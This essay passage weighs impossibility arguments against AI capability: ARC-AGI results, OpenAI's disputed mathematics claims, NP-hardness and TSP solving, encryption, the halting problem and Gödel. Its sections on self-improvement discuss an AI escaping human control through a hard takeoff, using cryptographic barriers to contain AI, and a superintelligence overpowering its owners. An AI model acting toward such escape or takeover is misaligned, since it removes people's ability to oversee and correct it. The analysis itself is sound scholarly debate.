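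Contamination is a good reason to distrust a score on an old public test, but not a reason to think the ability is missing, as Landgrebe and Smith themselves say. Based on their argument about non-ergodic processes, they predict that if testers keep their material secret and constantly renew it, machines will prove unable to cope with token sequences absent from their training.

### Puzzles and games made to be unfamiliar

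Chollet has spent years building tests of this kind. In the first, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers are of little use. The scores of OpenAI's GPT models rose from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a spending limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. It was one of the first reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

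Chollet said that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models", in a comment reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). He added that people would have to update all their intuitions about what AI can do. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but familiarity with the format does not explain its success with new rules. Chollet's assessment of o3 contradicts his earlier essay, in which he denied that AI could adapt to situations it wasn't designed for.

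He and his colleagues then made harder tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on ARC-AGI-2 in which 1,455 teams took part and the best entry reached 24%. The paper says the theme of the year was the "refinement loop", in which a system improves a candidate program for one puzzle over many rounds. This fits poorly with Chollet's old picture of a curve that users query for points between the examples, because such a system does much of its work after it has seen the puzzle.

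ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March 2026, is a set of small games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. Language and outside knowledge don't help. People could solve all the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a system loses points for using too many moves even when it wins, but the gap was still very wide. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff at ARC Prize, which runs the tests, read 160 records of play by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one common failure, a model saw correctly what a single move did but then formed a wrong theory of the whole game. In spring 2026, there was still good evidence for the claim that fitted systems cannot adapt to the unforeseen.

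It lost much of that evidence in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. The set-ups used different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long. OpenAI advertised the higher figure, and news outlets compared it with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

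The harness matters a great deal. When ARC Prize tested Astra at six reasoning settings, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the other. A sceptic can fairly credit part of the result to the engineers who designed the better memory. But neither harness contains the rules of any game, so the model still had to discover them. To learn what AI systems can do in practice, it makes sense to assess the model and its software together, because people use them together.

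ARC Prize also compared Astra's moves with those of about 500 members of the public. With the better harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of the levels. The organisation had expected that machines might need far more trial and error than people even when they won, and it reports that this expectation was wrong. But the comparison covers only what happens inside a game. Astra had an enormous amount of training before its first move, so its efficiency in the games doesn't show that it learns as efficiently as a person overall.

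Contamination might explain the result. ARC Prize scored Astra on unpublished games, but it publishes others of the same general type, and OpenAI may have used them for practice. This would make the format familiar, as with o3. A defender of the claim about ability can then say that the hidden games were close to the training data. But if "close" covers any game in which objects move by rules the player has to discover, the claim no longer rules out much.

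Landgrebe and Smith could better defend their theory by saying that it is about people and societies, not small games with fixed rules. ARC Prize also says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. It is therefore "not claiming that it is AGI", which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Chollet, a co-founder, reviewed that statement before publication, and the organisation now wants to test open-ended innovation. But Landgrebe and Smith predicted failure on any material that was missing from the training data, and Astra's result counts against a prediction that broad.

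### Mathematics that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics offer another kind of test, because a model cannot copy an answer that nobody has written down. Testers still have to check that no solution has already been published. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the website collecting these problems marks one as open when its owner, Thomas Bloom, doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had instead found solutions in existing papers that he had missed.

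The claims of 2026 are more substantial. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed an AI-generated disproof of a well-known Erdős conjecture and presented ten more results on long-standing problems. As Willison (2026) noted, OpenAI gave the cost as less than $2,000 per problem but didn't say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. In September the company published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that an unreleased model took about 88 hours to find it.

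On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model, grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each family answers one of those problems, the published successes are about 9% of the attempts. Nobody outside the company can check this properly, because OpenAI has not released the problems on which the model failed. Even a few correct proofs would show that the model can produce new mathematics, but anyone who wants to estimate how often it would succeed on their own problem needs to see the failures too.

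Success has been rarer on problems picked by outsiders. The software company MindStudio reports on its blog that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the open Erdős problems collected by the research institute Epoch, a score of 3%. This comparison is rough, because Astra may not be the model that produced the 722 manuscripts.

Many of the October results have been only partly checked. About 42% of the main ones come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but worries about the proofs that haven't been verified this way. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew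 three manuscripts because a sign error had spoiled one argument and two papers that relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Some manuscripts are so badly written that experts can't follow them. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper unintelligible.

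A Lean proof removes most of the doubt about the logic, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team, who found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code still solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

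OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, and outside experts were still examining them in November.

| Claim | What OpenAI released | Who is checking |
|---|---|---|
| The Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to point in every direction, holds in any number of dimensions | The model's output | Any mathematician who wants to |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slow exact methods for certain logic problems must be, is false | The model's output and a Lean proof | A group that includes two authors of the hypothesis |
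| Yang–Mills theory, on which particle physics rests, has a sound mathematical basis | Few details; the 1,147-page proof is still private | Five physicists |

The claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis matters to the debate about AI and limits because it would mean that an AI system had overturned an assumed limit on computation. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the experts checking it stress that their involvement doesn't certify the result. Even if the disproof is correct, the new method may be far too slow to use, and whether P equals NP would remain an open question.

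It is easier to check that these proofs are correct than to judge how far they are from the training data. A new proof can consist of known techniques combined in a new way, as many human proofs do. According to Infobae, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. The company denies it. If they are right, the Navier–Stokes solution was much closer to existing human work than it looked, but the allegation concerns only that solution and not the hundreds of other results.

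### What each version of the thesis can still claim

Lovelace's claim that machines do only what people order still holds in its loosest sense, since OpenAI set up the training and gave the model its problems. But Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the October questions itself, because they thought these were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have come up with them. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, people may have told the model nothing more specific than to find something worth proving.

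People can also still hold that language models process words without understanding what they mean, because checking a proof by computer doesn't test whether its author understood it. But they can no longer infer from this view that a model can't write a long, correct argument that nobody has written before.

Chollet's and Larson's claim that fitted systems cannot adapt to unforeseen situations needs the most revision. Read strictly, it conflicts with the ARC-AGI-3 results and with the new proofs that have passed verification. It is still reasonable to make the narrower claim that these systems cannot adapt in work where feedback comes late, goals are vague or the rules change along the way, such as running a school or negotiating a peace. Nobody has shown results in such work comparable to the clearest successes, which come from fields where a computer can check an answer or a game immediately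 shows the effect of a move, and where developers can also produce training data without people. Success in such work would refute the narrower claim too, but researchers have barely begun to build tests for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor never based their forecast of slow social change on a limit to what AI systems can do, so they don't need to withdraw it.

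## Six questions for any impossibility theorem, tried on hard search problems

Test results show what AI systems can do now. Critics who cite theorems make a stronger claim, that no system of this kind will ever do certain things. But a theorem proves only what it states, under the conditions it states. Six questions help determine whether a given theorem applies.

1. Which problem exactly does the theorem cover? Theorists have proved that working out who is winning in Go becomes extremely hard as the board grows. But people play Go on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and a theorem about ever larger boards doesn't tell anyone how well a program can play on that one.
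2. Does it concern the worst case or typical cases? Quicksort, a common method of sorting a list, can need hundreds of billions of steps for a million items if the list is an unlucky one. On a typical list it needs tens of millions.
3. Does it rule out only exact answers, or also answers that are near enough? A delivery firm saves almost as much fuel with a route 1% longer than the best one.
4. Which machine does it assume, with how much time and memory and which tools? Some limits hold for ordinary computers but not for quantum computers, and some hold only for programs that make no random choices.
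5. Does it bind people and organisations too? If it does, it cannot show that machines will fall short of people.
6. Does the outcome at issue require solving the problem? A warehouse robot with poor vision can still find its way if the owner puts barcodes on the floor.

Hard search problems are a good test case for these questions because critics of AI often rely on them, and mathematicians have spent about seventy years finding out how hard they are in practice.

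### P, NP and NP-hard

Complexity theory measures how the number of steps a program needs grows with the length *n* of its input. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class P if some program always answers it correctly in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. For example, the question "Is there a round trip through these cities of at most 1,000 km?" is in NP because the trip itself is the evidence, and a program can check its length by adding up the distances.

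A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time program for it would yield a polynomial-time program for every problem in NP. One example is the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a given set of cities. If P and NP are different, no program can solve every instance of it exactly in polynomial time.

The difference between polynomial and exponential growth is usually enormous. For *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, *n*² steps take a hundred-thousandth of a second and 2ⁿ steps take 4 × 10¹³ years. But the classes describe how the number of steps grows with *n*, which doesn't determine how long a program takes for a particular *n*. A program that needs *n*¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but useless even for *n* = 2, and one that needs 1.0001ⁿ steps is exponential but still fast for *n* = 10,000.

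### How to solve a problem with 85,900 cities

A computer checking a billion round trips a second would need nearly two years to check all 19!/2 (about 6 × 10¹⁶) trips through twenty cities. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route through 22 cities. That figure is about right for a program that checks every trip, but the best route can be found without checking them all.

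Suppose two partial trips start from home, visit the same ten cities and end in the same city. The longer one cannot be part of the best round trip, so the program can discard it. A method that does this throughout needs roughly *n*² × 2ⁿ steps, or about two seconds for 22 cities at a billion steps a second. The number of possible answers is therefore a poor guide to the work needed to find the best one.

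This method still takes exponential time and would be hopeless for thousands of cities. Larger instances need arguments that rule out huge numbers of trips at once. Imagine six towns, three on each of two islands. Towns on the same island are one hour apart, and every ferry crossing takes ten hours. There are 60 round trips. Each has six legs, and at least two of those must be crossings, so no trip can take less than 4 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 24 hours. A trip that covers one island, crosses, covers the other and returns takes 24 hours, so it must be optimal, and we can establish this without checking the other 59 trips.

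Concorde, the program behind the largest exact solutions, finds such arguments automatically. It starts with an easier problem in which the salesman's route may split, with half going along each of two roads. It then adds rules that every real round trip obeys, like the rule about ferry crossings, and each rule can raise the minimum length that the program has proved. If the best answer still contains fractions, the program picks a road and repeats the process separately for trips that use it and trips that don't.

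In 1954, researchers used an early form of this method to solve a 49-city problem. By 2006 the record was 85,900 cities, according to a list kept by the University of Waterloo. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) reports that the solution took more than 136 years of processor time, spread over many processors. Checking the proof with a separate program took about 569 hours. Confirming that no shorter tour exists is far more work than adding up the length of one tour.

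Finding a good answer takes much less time than proving that it is the best. The Korean problem has about 2 × 10³⁶⁷³⁰⁸ possible round trips. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun reported a trip only 0.09% longer than the optimum within an hour of receiving the data. The next day he had the shortest trip, but proving that it was the shortest took another three months and about 44 years of processor time.

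Even without an exact solution, a proven minimum shows how much room for improvement is left. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* describes the problem of finding the shortest trip through 1,904,711 towns and research stations around the globe. The best known trip, from October 2025, is about 7.5 million km long. It is at most 0.0471% longer than the optimum, so no intelligence could shorten it by more than about 3,540 km.

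None of this contradicts the theorem, which is about a method that would be exact and fast on every instance. Some instances are hard to solve, and size alone doesn't determine which ones. The University of Waterloo's *FNC19402*, a log for a problem with only 19,402 points, lists it as unsolved, although the best trip found is 12 units longer than the proven lower bound of 59,275.

Near-optimal answers can also be hard to guarantee. Suppose someone had a fast program that always found a trip at most twice as long as the best, whatever the distances. We could give it a map of *n* towns, with some pairs joined by roads of length 1, and enter a length of 2*n* + 1 for every missing road. If a round trip along real roads exists, its length is *n*, so the program must return a trip no longer than 2*n*, which cannot use any missing road. If no such trip exists, every answer is longer than 2*n*.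 The program would therefore decide whether a round trip along real roads exists, which is an NP-complete problem (both in NP and NP-hard). The same argument works for any fixed factor in place of two. It doesn't apply to real distances, because the direct way between two towns is never longer than a detour, and under that condition fast methods with guarantees exist.

### Logical formulas and proteins

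A satisfiability problem is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by choosing "true" or "false" for each variable. The formula "(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)" is true if A and C are true and B is false. Satisfiability is NP-complete, and with *n* variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices. Engineers still solve such problems with programs called SAT solvers, which they use to look for security flaws and check proofs.

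The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites 2012 work by Jussi Rintanen, who turned planning problems into formulas. One formula had almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses, the short "or" statements that make it up. The number of possible ways to set the variables has about six million digits. His program solved the formula in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate the problem into a formula, and never had to take back a guess. Rintanen called this an extreme case, and most of his formulas had fewer than two million variables.

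Much smaller formulas can defeat the usual solvers. One family of formulas states that 21 pigeons sit in 20 holes with no hole shared, and so on for larger numbers. A person sees immediately that this is impossible. But most solvers rely at their core on a single rule of inference, and logicians have proved that the number of steps needed to refute these formulas with that rule grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. This limit applies to one method, and people who meet it can switch to another, such as a program that can count, which refutes these formulas easily.

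Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam uses protein folding to show how little raw computing power can achieve against a hard problem. He points out that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, yet chemistry is still hard to simulate. Exact calculations become infeasible beyond a few electrons. Theorists have also proved that folding is NP-hard even in simplified models where the chain lies on a grid.

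In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, nevertheless predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It had learned from known structures and from comparisons between related proteins in different species. It did not solve the general problem, since living things use proteins that fold reliably, which are a tiny and unusual share of all possible chains. AlphaFold gave biologists studying the shapes of ordinary proteins most of what they needed, but it is less dependable for proteins that have few known relatives or no fixed shape. It also predicts the final shape without simulating how the chain gets there, so biologists who study the folding process still need other methods.

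### The combinatorial explosion

The argument that hard problems limit AI is more than fifty years old. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI research. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and other scientists' comments. Lighthill approved in principle of what he called "Advanced Automation", in which machines replace people for specific purposes, but found that it worked only when programmers put in a lot of detailed knowledge about the task. He gave one general reason for the failure of more ambitious programs, the "combinatorial explosion". As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its items grows far faster. Ten items form 1,024 possible groups, and a hundred form about 10³⁰.

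Lighthill was right about the programs of his time, many of which searched through combinations with little guidance. Combinatorial explosion affects programs that try out combinations, but he treated it as a property of the tasks themselves. Ordinary phones now recognise handwriting, recognise speech and translate between languages. He thought handwriting recognition was "completely out of reach", that programs could learn to recognise spoken words only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits, and that machine translation had poor prospects.

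He knew that programs could avoid much of the search by using heuristics, or rules of thumb. But he counted this as a setback for AI, because the rules came from human experience. The objection was reasonable when programmers had to write every rule themselves. It became much weaker once programs could learn such rules from examples or, as in reinforcement learning, from their own attempts.

John McCarthy, who had helped to name the field, wrote one of the sharpest replies. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he says that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He admits that some of them had been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. He was too optimistic himself, and mentions a £250 bet on how well computers would play chess by 1978, which he later lost. Lighthill's scepticism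 was fairly accurate for the next few years, but became less so over the next fifty.

### Would self-improvement stall?

Naam uses the argument to reject the feared "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one, ever faster, until the latest version is far beyond human control. He believes that people can in principle build digital minds, and that nothing in neuroscience, computation or philosophy prevents it. But he argues that interesting problems rarely scale linearly. In chemistry, the fastest approximate methods need about *N*² steps for a system of size *N*, and they are also the least accurate.

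He supposes that designing intelligence is an *N*² problem too, and that an AI is twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. Its successor would then be 40% more intelligent and the next version only 19% more, with a total gain of no more than a doubling. He doesn't give a formula, but his figures fit a rule by which each improvement factor is the square root of the one before. The factor of 2 between the team and the first AI becomes 2^(1/2) ≈ 1.41, then 2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19, and so on. Multiplied together, the gains after the first AI come to

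$$2^{1/2}\times 2^{1/4}\times 2^{1/8}\times\cdots = 2^{1/2+1/4+1/8+\cdots} = 2$$

The ceiling comes from this rule, and quadratic difficulty alone does not imply it. Here is another way to model the same idea. Suppose that reaching ability *I* takes *I*ᵏ units of research in total, and that a system of ability *I* does *I* units of research a year. Then

$$k\,I^{\,k-1}\,\frac{dI}{dt}=I$$

The exponent *k* is how steeply the difficulty rises, and *k* = 2 is Naam's assumption. The table shows how many years each doubling of ability takes.

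| Difficulty | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| *k* = 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| *k* = 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| *k* = 3 | 4.5 | 18 | 72 |

Naam is right that the difficulty matters a great deal. Each doubling comes faster than the last only if *k* is below 1. (With *k* = 0.5, ability would become infinite after one year, so the model must break down before then.) With *k* = 2, ability grows at a constant rate, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. But ability has no ceiling in any row, and even with *k* = 3 it keeps growing, though very slowly.

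The model also leaves out resources. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computing, whereas a capable system could earn or obtain more. If a system with twice the ability also has twice the hardware, its research output grows with the square of its ability. For *k* = 2, every doubling then takes about 1.4 years. A modest change in the assumption about resources therefore turns slowing growth into exponential growth, and we can't use complexity theory to determine which assumption is right.

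Naam also cites companies such as Intel, which used tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which then helped to design the next generation. This produced Moore's law, a doubling at roughly constant intervals, but no takeoff. That is a fair reason to doubt that every feedback loop leads to a takeoff. But steady doubling for decades is also very different from a process that stops after one doubling. Chip companies also kept increasing their research spending, so the example doesn't show how fast processors would have improved with constant effort.

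Replying to Naam in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compares the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of extraterrestrial civilisations by multiplying several factors that nobody knows precisely. The comparison applies to both sides of this dispute, because anyone can get a takeoff or a stall from such a model by choosing the exponent. The exponent therefore has to come from measurements of AI research.

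### The premises between hardness and harmlessness

Naam's conclusion is about the speed of self-improvement. A broader argument is that AI will never change the world much, because machines and people face the same hard problems. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, lays out this argument in eight steps and argues against most of them. The table summarizes the steps.

| Step in the argument | Objection |
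|---|---|
| 1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse | The proofs usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and an agent can often approximate, specialise or change the task |
| 2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small | People solve some very large instances |
| 3. So the best agent solves only slightly larger instances than others | Better code and hardware can make a program thousands of times faster, and an agent can also use more machines |
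| 4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards | In a race or a market, a small lead can win everything |
| 5. Slightly greater rewards have small long-term effects | Small advantages compound |
| 6. So any one AI has only small long-term effects | This depends on steps 1 to 5 |
| 7. All AIs together have only small long-term effects | People can copy a program as often as their hardware allows |
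| 8. So AI will change little | This depends on all the others |

The first step mistakenly treats a theorem about all instances as a fact about the ones people care about, an error the travelling-salesman problem illustrates. Some critics argue that learning to behave like a person is itself intractable, but that argument depends on theorems about learning and needs separate examination.

A chess example in the essay shows how advantages compound. By the usual rating formula, the best program of 2016 would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If we ignore draws and treat this as a 94% chance of winning each game, the program would have about a 99.8% chance of winning at least three games out of five.

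However, rejecting the fourth step does not establish its opposite, because some tasks leave little room for improvement. A cleverer rival could barely improve on a planner that is already within 0.05% of the best possible route, at least on that problem. According to the essay, a shipping firm could still gain a major advantage by removing the last 1% or 2% of inefficiency, because its profits are only a few percent of its revenue. Both points can be true, since many firms are further from the optimum than the record-holders. The value of extra intelligence therefore has to be judged task by task.

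Errors can compound just as advantages can. A plan with 100 steps that each work 99% of the time succeeds only about 37% of the time, if the steps are independent and nobody corrects failures. Naam warns that an AI redesigning itself by approximate methods may get wrong answers. Compounding error is a better objection to long, unsupervised plans than the NP-hardness of any step, but it is weaker when the system can test each step and try again.

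### People face the same limits

Scott Aaronson, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length, argues that if P and NP differ, the difference limits all ordinary digital computation and plausibly human brains too. We therefore can't infer from it whether machines or people are better at anything. He adds that a proof that P equals NP might hasten a robot uprising but would not guarantee one.

McCarthy had made a related point against Lighthill, arguing that how a solver must approach a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess, he said, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Players who look ahead can still differ greatly in how far they see and how well they choose which moves to examine.

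The essay also quotes the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who argued that some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers, so people who work on them need not fear for their jobs. But he also named chess and Go as games in which programs had already surpassed people. When generalized to boards of any size, those games are at least as hard as the problems in NP, and that hardness didn't stop programs from surpassing human players. Hardness leaves many problems unsolved, but it gives no reason to expect that people will be the ones to solve them.

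Adams draws comfort from these shared barriers, and he is right that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. But it might still be able to do a great deal before reaching them. In a comment below *10 quick takes about AGI*, the post's author observes that designing a processor by trying random arrangements would also run into a combinatorial explosion. Human engineers design processors anyway, though evolution produced none in billions of years.

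Diminishing returns are still real. OpenAI's o3, for instance, gained only about 12 points on ARC-AGI-1 from 172 times as much computing. Brains seem to follow a similar pattern. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists 250,000 neurons for a fly, 71 million for a mouse, 760 million for a cat and 86 billion for a human. A mouse therefore has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, but few people would call it 284 times as clever. Yet the step from other apes to humans changed the planet. Forecasting AI from diminishing returns requires knowing both how steeply returns diminish in AI research and what the remaining gains can do.

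### Encryption, where hardness does bind

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A common kind of key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, which allows 2¹²⁸ or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. For a machine that tries 10¹⁸ keys a second, going through all of them takes

$$\frac{2^{128}}{10^{18}\text{ per second}}\approx 3.4\times10^{20}\text{ seconds}\approx 10^{13}\text{ years}$$

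That is several hundred times the age of the universe. On average the machine would find the key halfway through, which would still take far too long. Even a machine a million times faster would need about ten million years to try every key.

The same kind of calculation was misleading for twenty cities, because clever methods avoid checking every trip. Cipher designers try to prevent such shortcuts. A small change to a good round trip usually gives another fairly good one, so a program can improve its answer bit by bit. But in a sound cipher, a key with one wrong digit produces gibberish, just as a key with sixty wrong digits does, so an attacker can't tell when a key is close and couldn't use a nearly right one anyway.

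The typical case also has to be hard. Users draw their keys at random, so a cipher that is secure for only one key in a thousand is worthless. NP-hardness doesn't guarantee that typical instances are hard, because it requires only that some be hard. In 1978 the cryptographers Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on the NP-complete problem of choosing items that add up to a given weight. Adi Shamir broke it a few years later. The general problem was as hard as ever, but the instances the cipher produced had a hidden structure that he found a fast way to exploit.

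Nobody has proved that today's ciphers are secure. If P equals NP and someone finds a practical method, attackers could break nearly all of them, as Adams notes. Even if P and NP differ, a particular cipher may have a weakness. Experts have failed to break the best ciphers for decades, which is strong evidence that they are secure, but AI systems that do original mathematics may find weaknesses that people have missed. Security also depends on the attacker's machine, since a large quantum computer could in principle find a 128-bit key in about 2⁶⁴ steps. Engineers can counter this by doubling the length of the key.

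With these reservations, encryption is the clearest case of a hard problem that would stop a very capable AI. Typical instances are hard, a nearly correct answer is worthless, and the margin is so large that better hardware barely matters. Adams wants engineers to use problems of this kind to build barriers around AI. That could work where the system can do damage only by solving the problem, for instance by forging a digital signature that a machine requires before it accepts a command. *10 quick takes about AGI* also predicts that some ciphers would withstand a superintelligence, but doubts that this would protect people, because such a machine might be able to take both the computer and its owner apart, atom by atom. That scenario is speculative, but ordinary attackers already bypass encryption by stealing keys.

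## Problems no program can solve, and whether people escape them

With enough time, a computer could break any of these ciphers by trying every key. No program can solve certain other problems, even with unlimited time and memory. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever.

It can be hard to tell whether even a short program will ever stop. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false. A program that solved the halting problem would therefore settle this conjecture and many others.

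### Why no program solves the halting problem

Suppose someone claims to have such a program, H. Given the text of any program and an input, H always correctly prints "stops" or "runs forever". We can then write a program D, which takes the text of a program P and does the following.

1. D uses H to find out whether P stops when its input is P's own text.
2. If H prints "stops", D goes into an endless loop.
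3. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.

A program can take its own text as input. A word counter, for example, can count the words in the file that contains its code. When D is given its own text, it loops forever if H prints "stops" and stops if H prints "runs forever", so H is wrong either way. The argument works for any H, so no program can correctly predict in every case whether a program will stop.

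The proof does not rule out deciding whether a particular program stops. For any single program, one of two trivial programs gives the right answer, either the one that always prints "stops" or the one that always prints "runs forever". The difficulty is finding one method that works for infinitely many cases. In 2024 an online group called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished determining which Turing machines with five states and two symbols stop when started on a blank tape. The slowest one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. Among the six-state machines, the group soon found one whose behaviour depends on a problem about whole numbers that mathematicians did not know how to solve.

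A program can also avoid mistakes by sometimes printing "don't know". It might run P for a million steps, print "stops" if P stops, print "runs forever" if P returns to an earlier state, and otherwise print "don't know". Software companies use much more sophisticated checkers of this kind. In the 2000s, Microsoft researchers built Terminator, which could prove that many pieces of Windows driver code always finish.

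Real computers also have finite memory, which makes the halting problem decidable in principle. A machine with one kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and so 2⁸¹⁹² (about 10²⁴⁶⁶) possible states. If it receives no new input and makes no random choices, then after that many steps it has either stopped or repeated a state, and a machine that repeats a state loops forever. But nobody can wait for 10²⁴⁶⁶ steps, so for many programs this guarantee has no practical value.

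### Gödel's theorem and its conditions

In 1931, five years before Turing's proof, the logician Kurt Gödel had found a similar limit on mathematical proof. His first incompleteness theorem is about formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting assumptions, and rules for deriving further statements from them. The theorem has three conditions:

- A program can check whether any given text is a valid proof in the system.
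- The system can prove basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers.
- The system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

Every system that meets these conditions leaves some statement about whole numbers undecided, because it can neither prove nor disprove it.

The halting problem shows why. Mathematicians can translate "program P never stops" into a statement about whole numbers. Suppose a system proved only true statements and could prove or disprove every such statement. A computer could then go through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one that P stops or one that P never stops. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. This argument assumes that the system proves nothing false. Gödel needed a weaker assumption, and in 1936 the logician Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough.

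Gödel's own proof constructs a statement G that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, so G is true. Gödel's second theorem states that such a system also cannot prove its own consistency.

The conditions matter, because arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a formal system that settles every question in it. A statement that one system cannot prove may also be easy to prove in another. The usual axioms for whole numbers are too weak to prove Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences grow enormously but always come back down to zero. Mathematicians prove it with set theory. They could also add G to a system as an axiom, but the enlarged system would have a new undecided statement.

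### The argument that people see further

Turing's 1950 paper discusses what he called the "mathematical objection": for any machine that answers questions, a logician can construct a question that it will answer wrongly or not at all, so people may conclude that they are superior to machines. Turing replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that finding a question one machine can't answer correctly does not make a person superior to all machines, since another machine might answer it correctly.

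The Oxford philosopher John Lucas was not satisfied with this reply. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that a certain machine is a complete model of a person's mind.
2. A machine follows fixed rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
3. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, there is a statement G that the machine cannot produce as true.
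4. The person can see that G is true.
5. So the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.

Lucas's argument is meant to work against whichever machine an opponent proposes, so he does not need to beat all machines at once. In a later retrospect, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) admitted that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies more directly to machines. He preferred Gödel's because it raises questions about truth, and he argues that people recognise a truth that the machine cannot prove. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the argument, if successful, would refute the theory that the mind is a computer and end the hope of building a machine with all human cognitive abilities.

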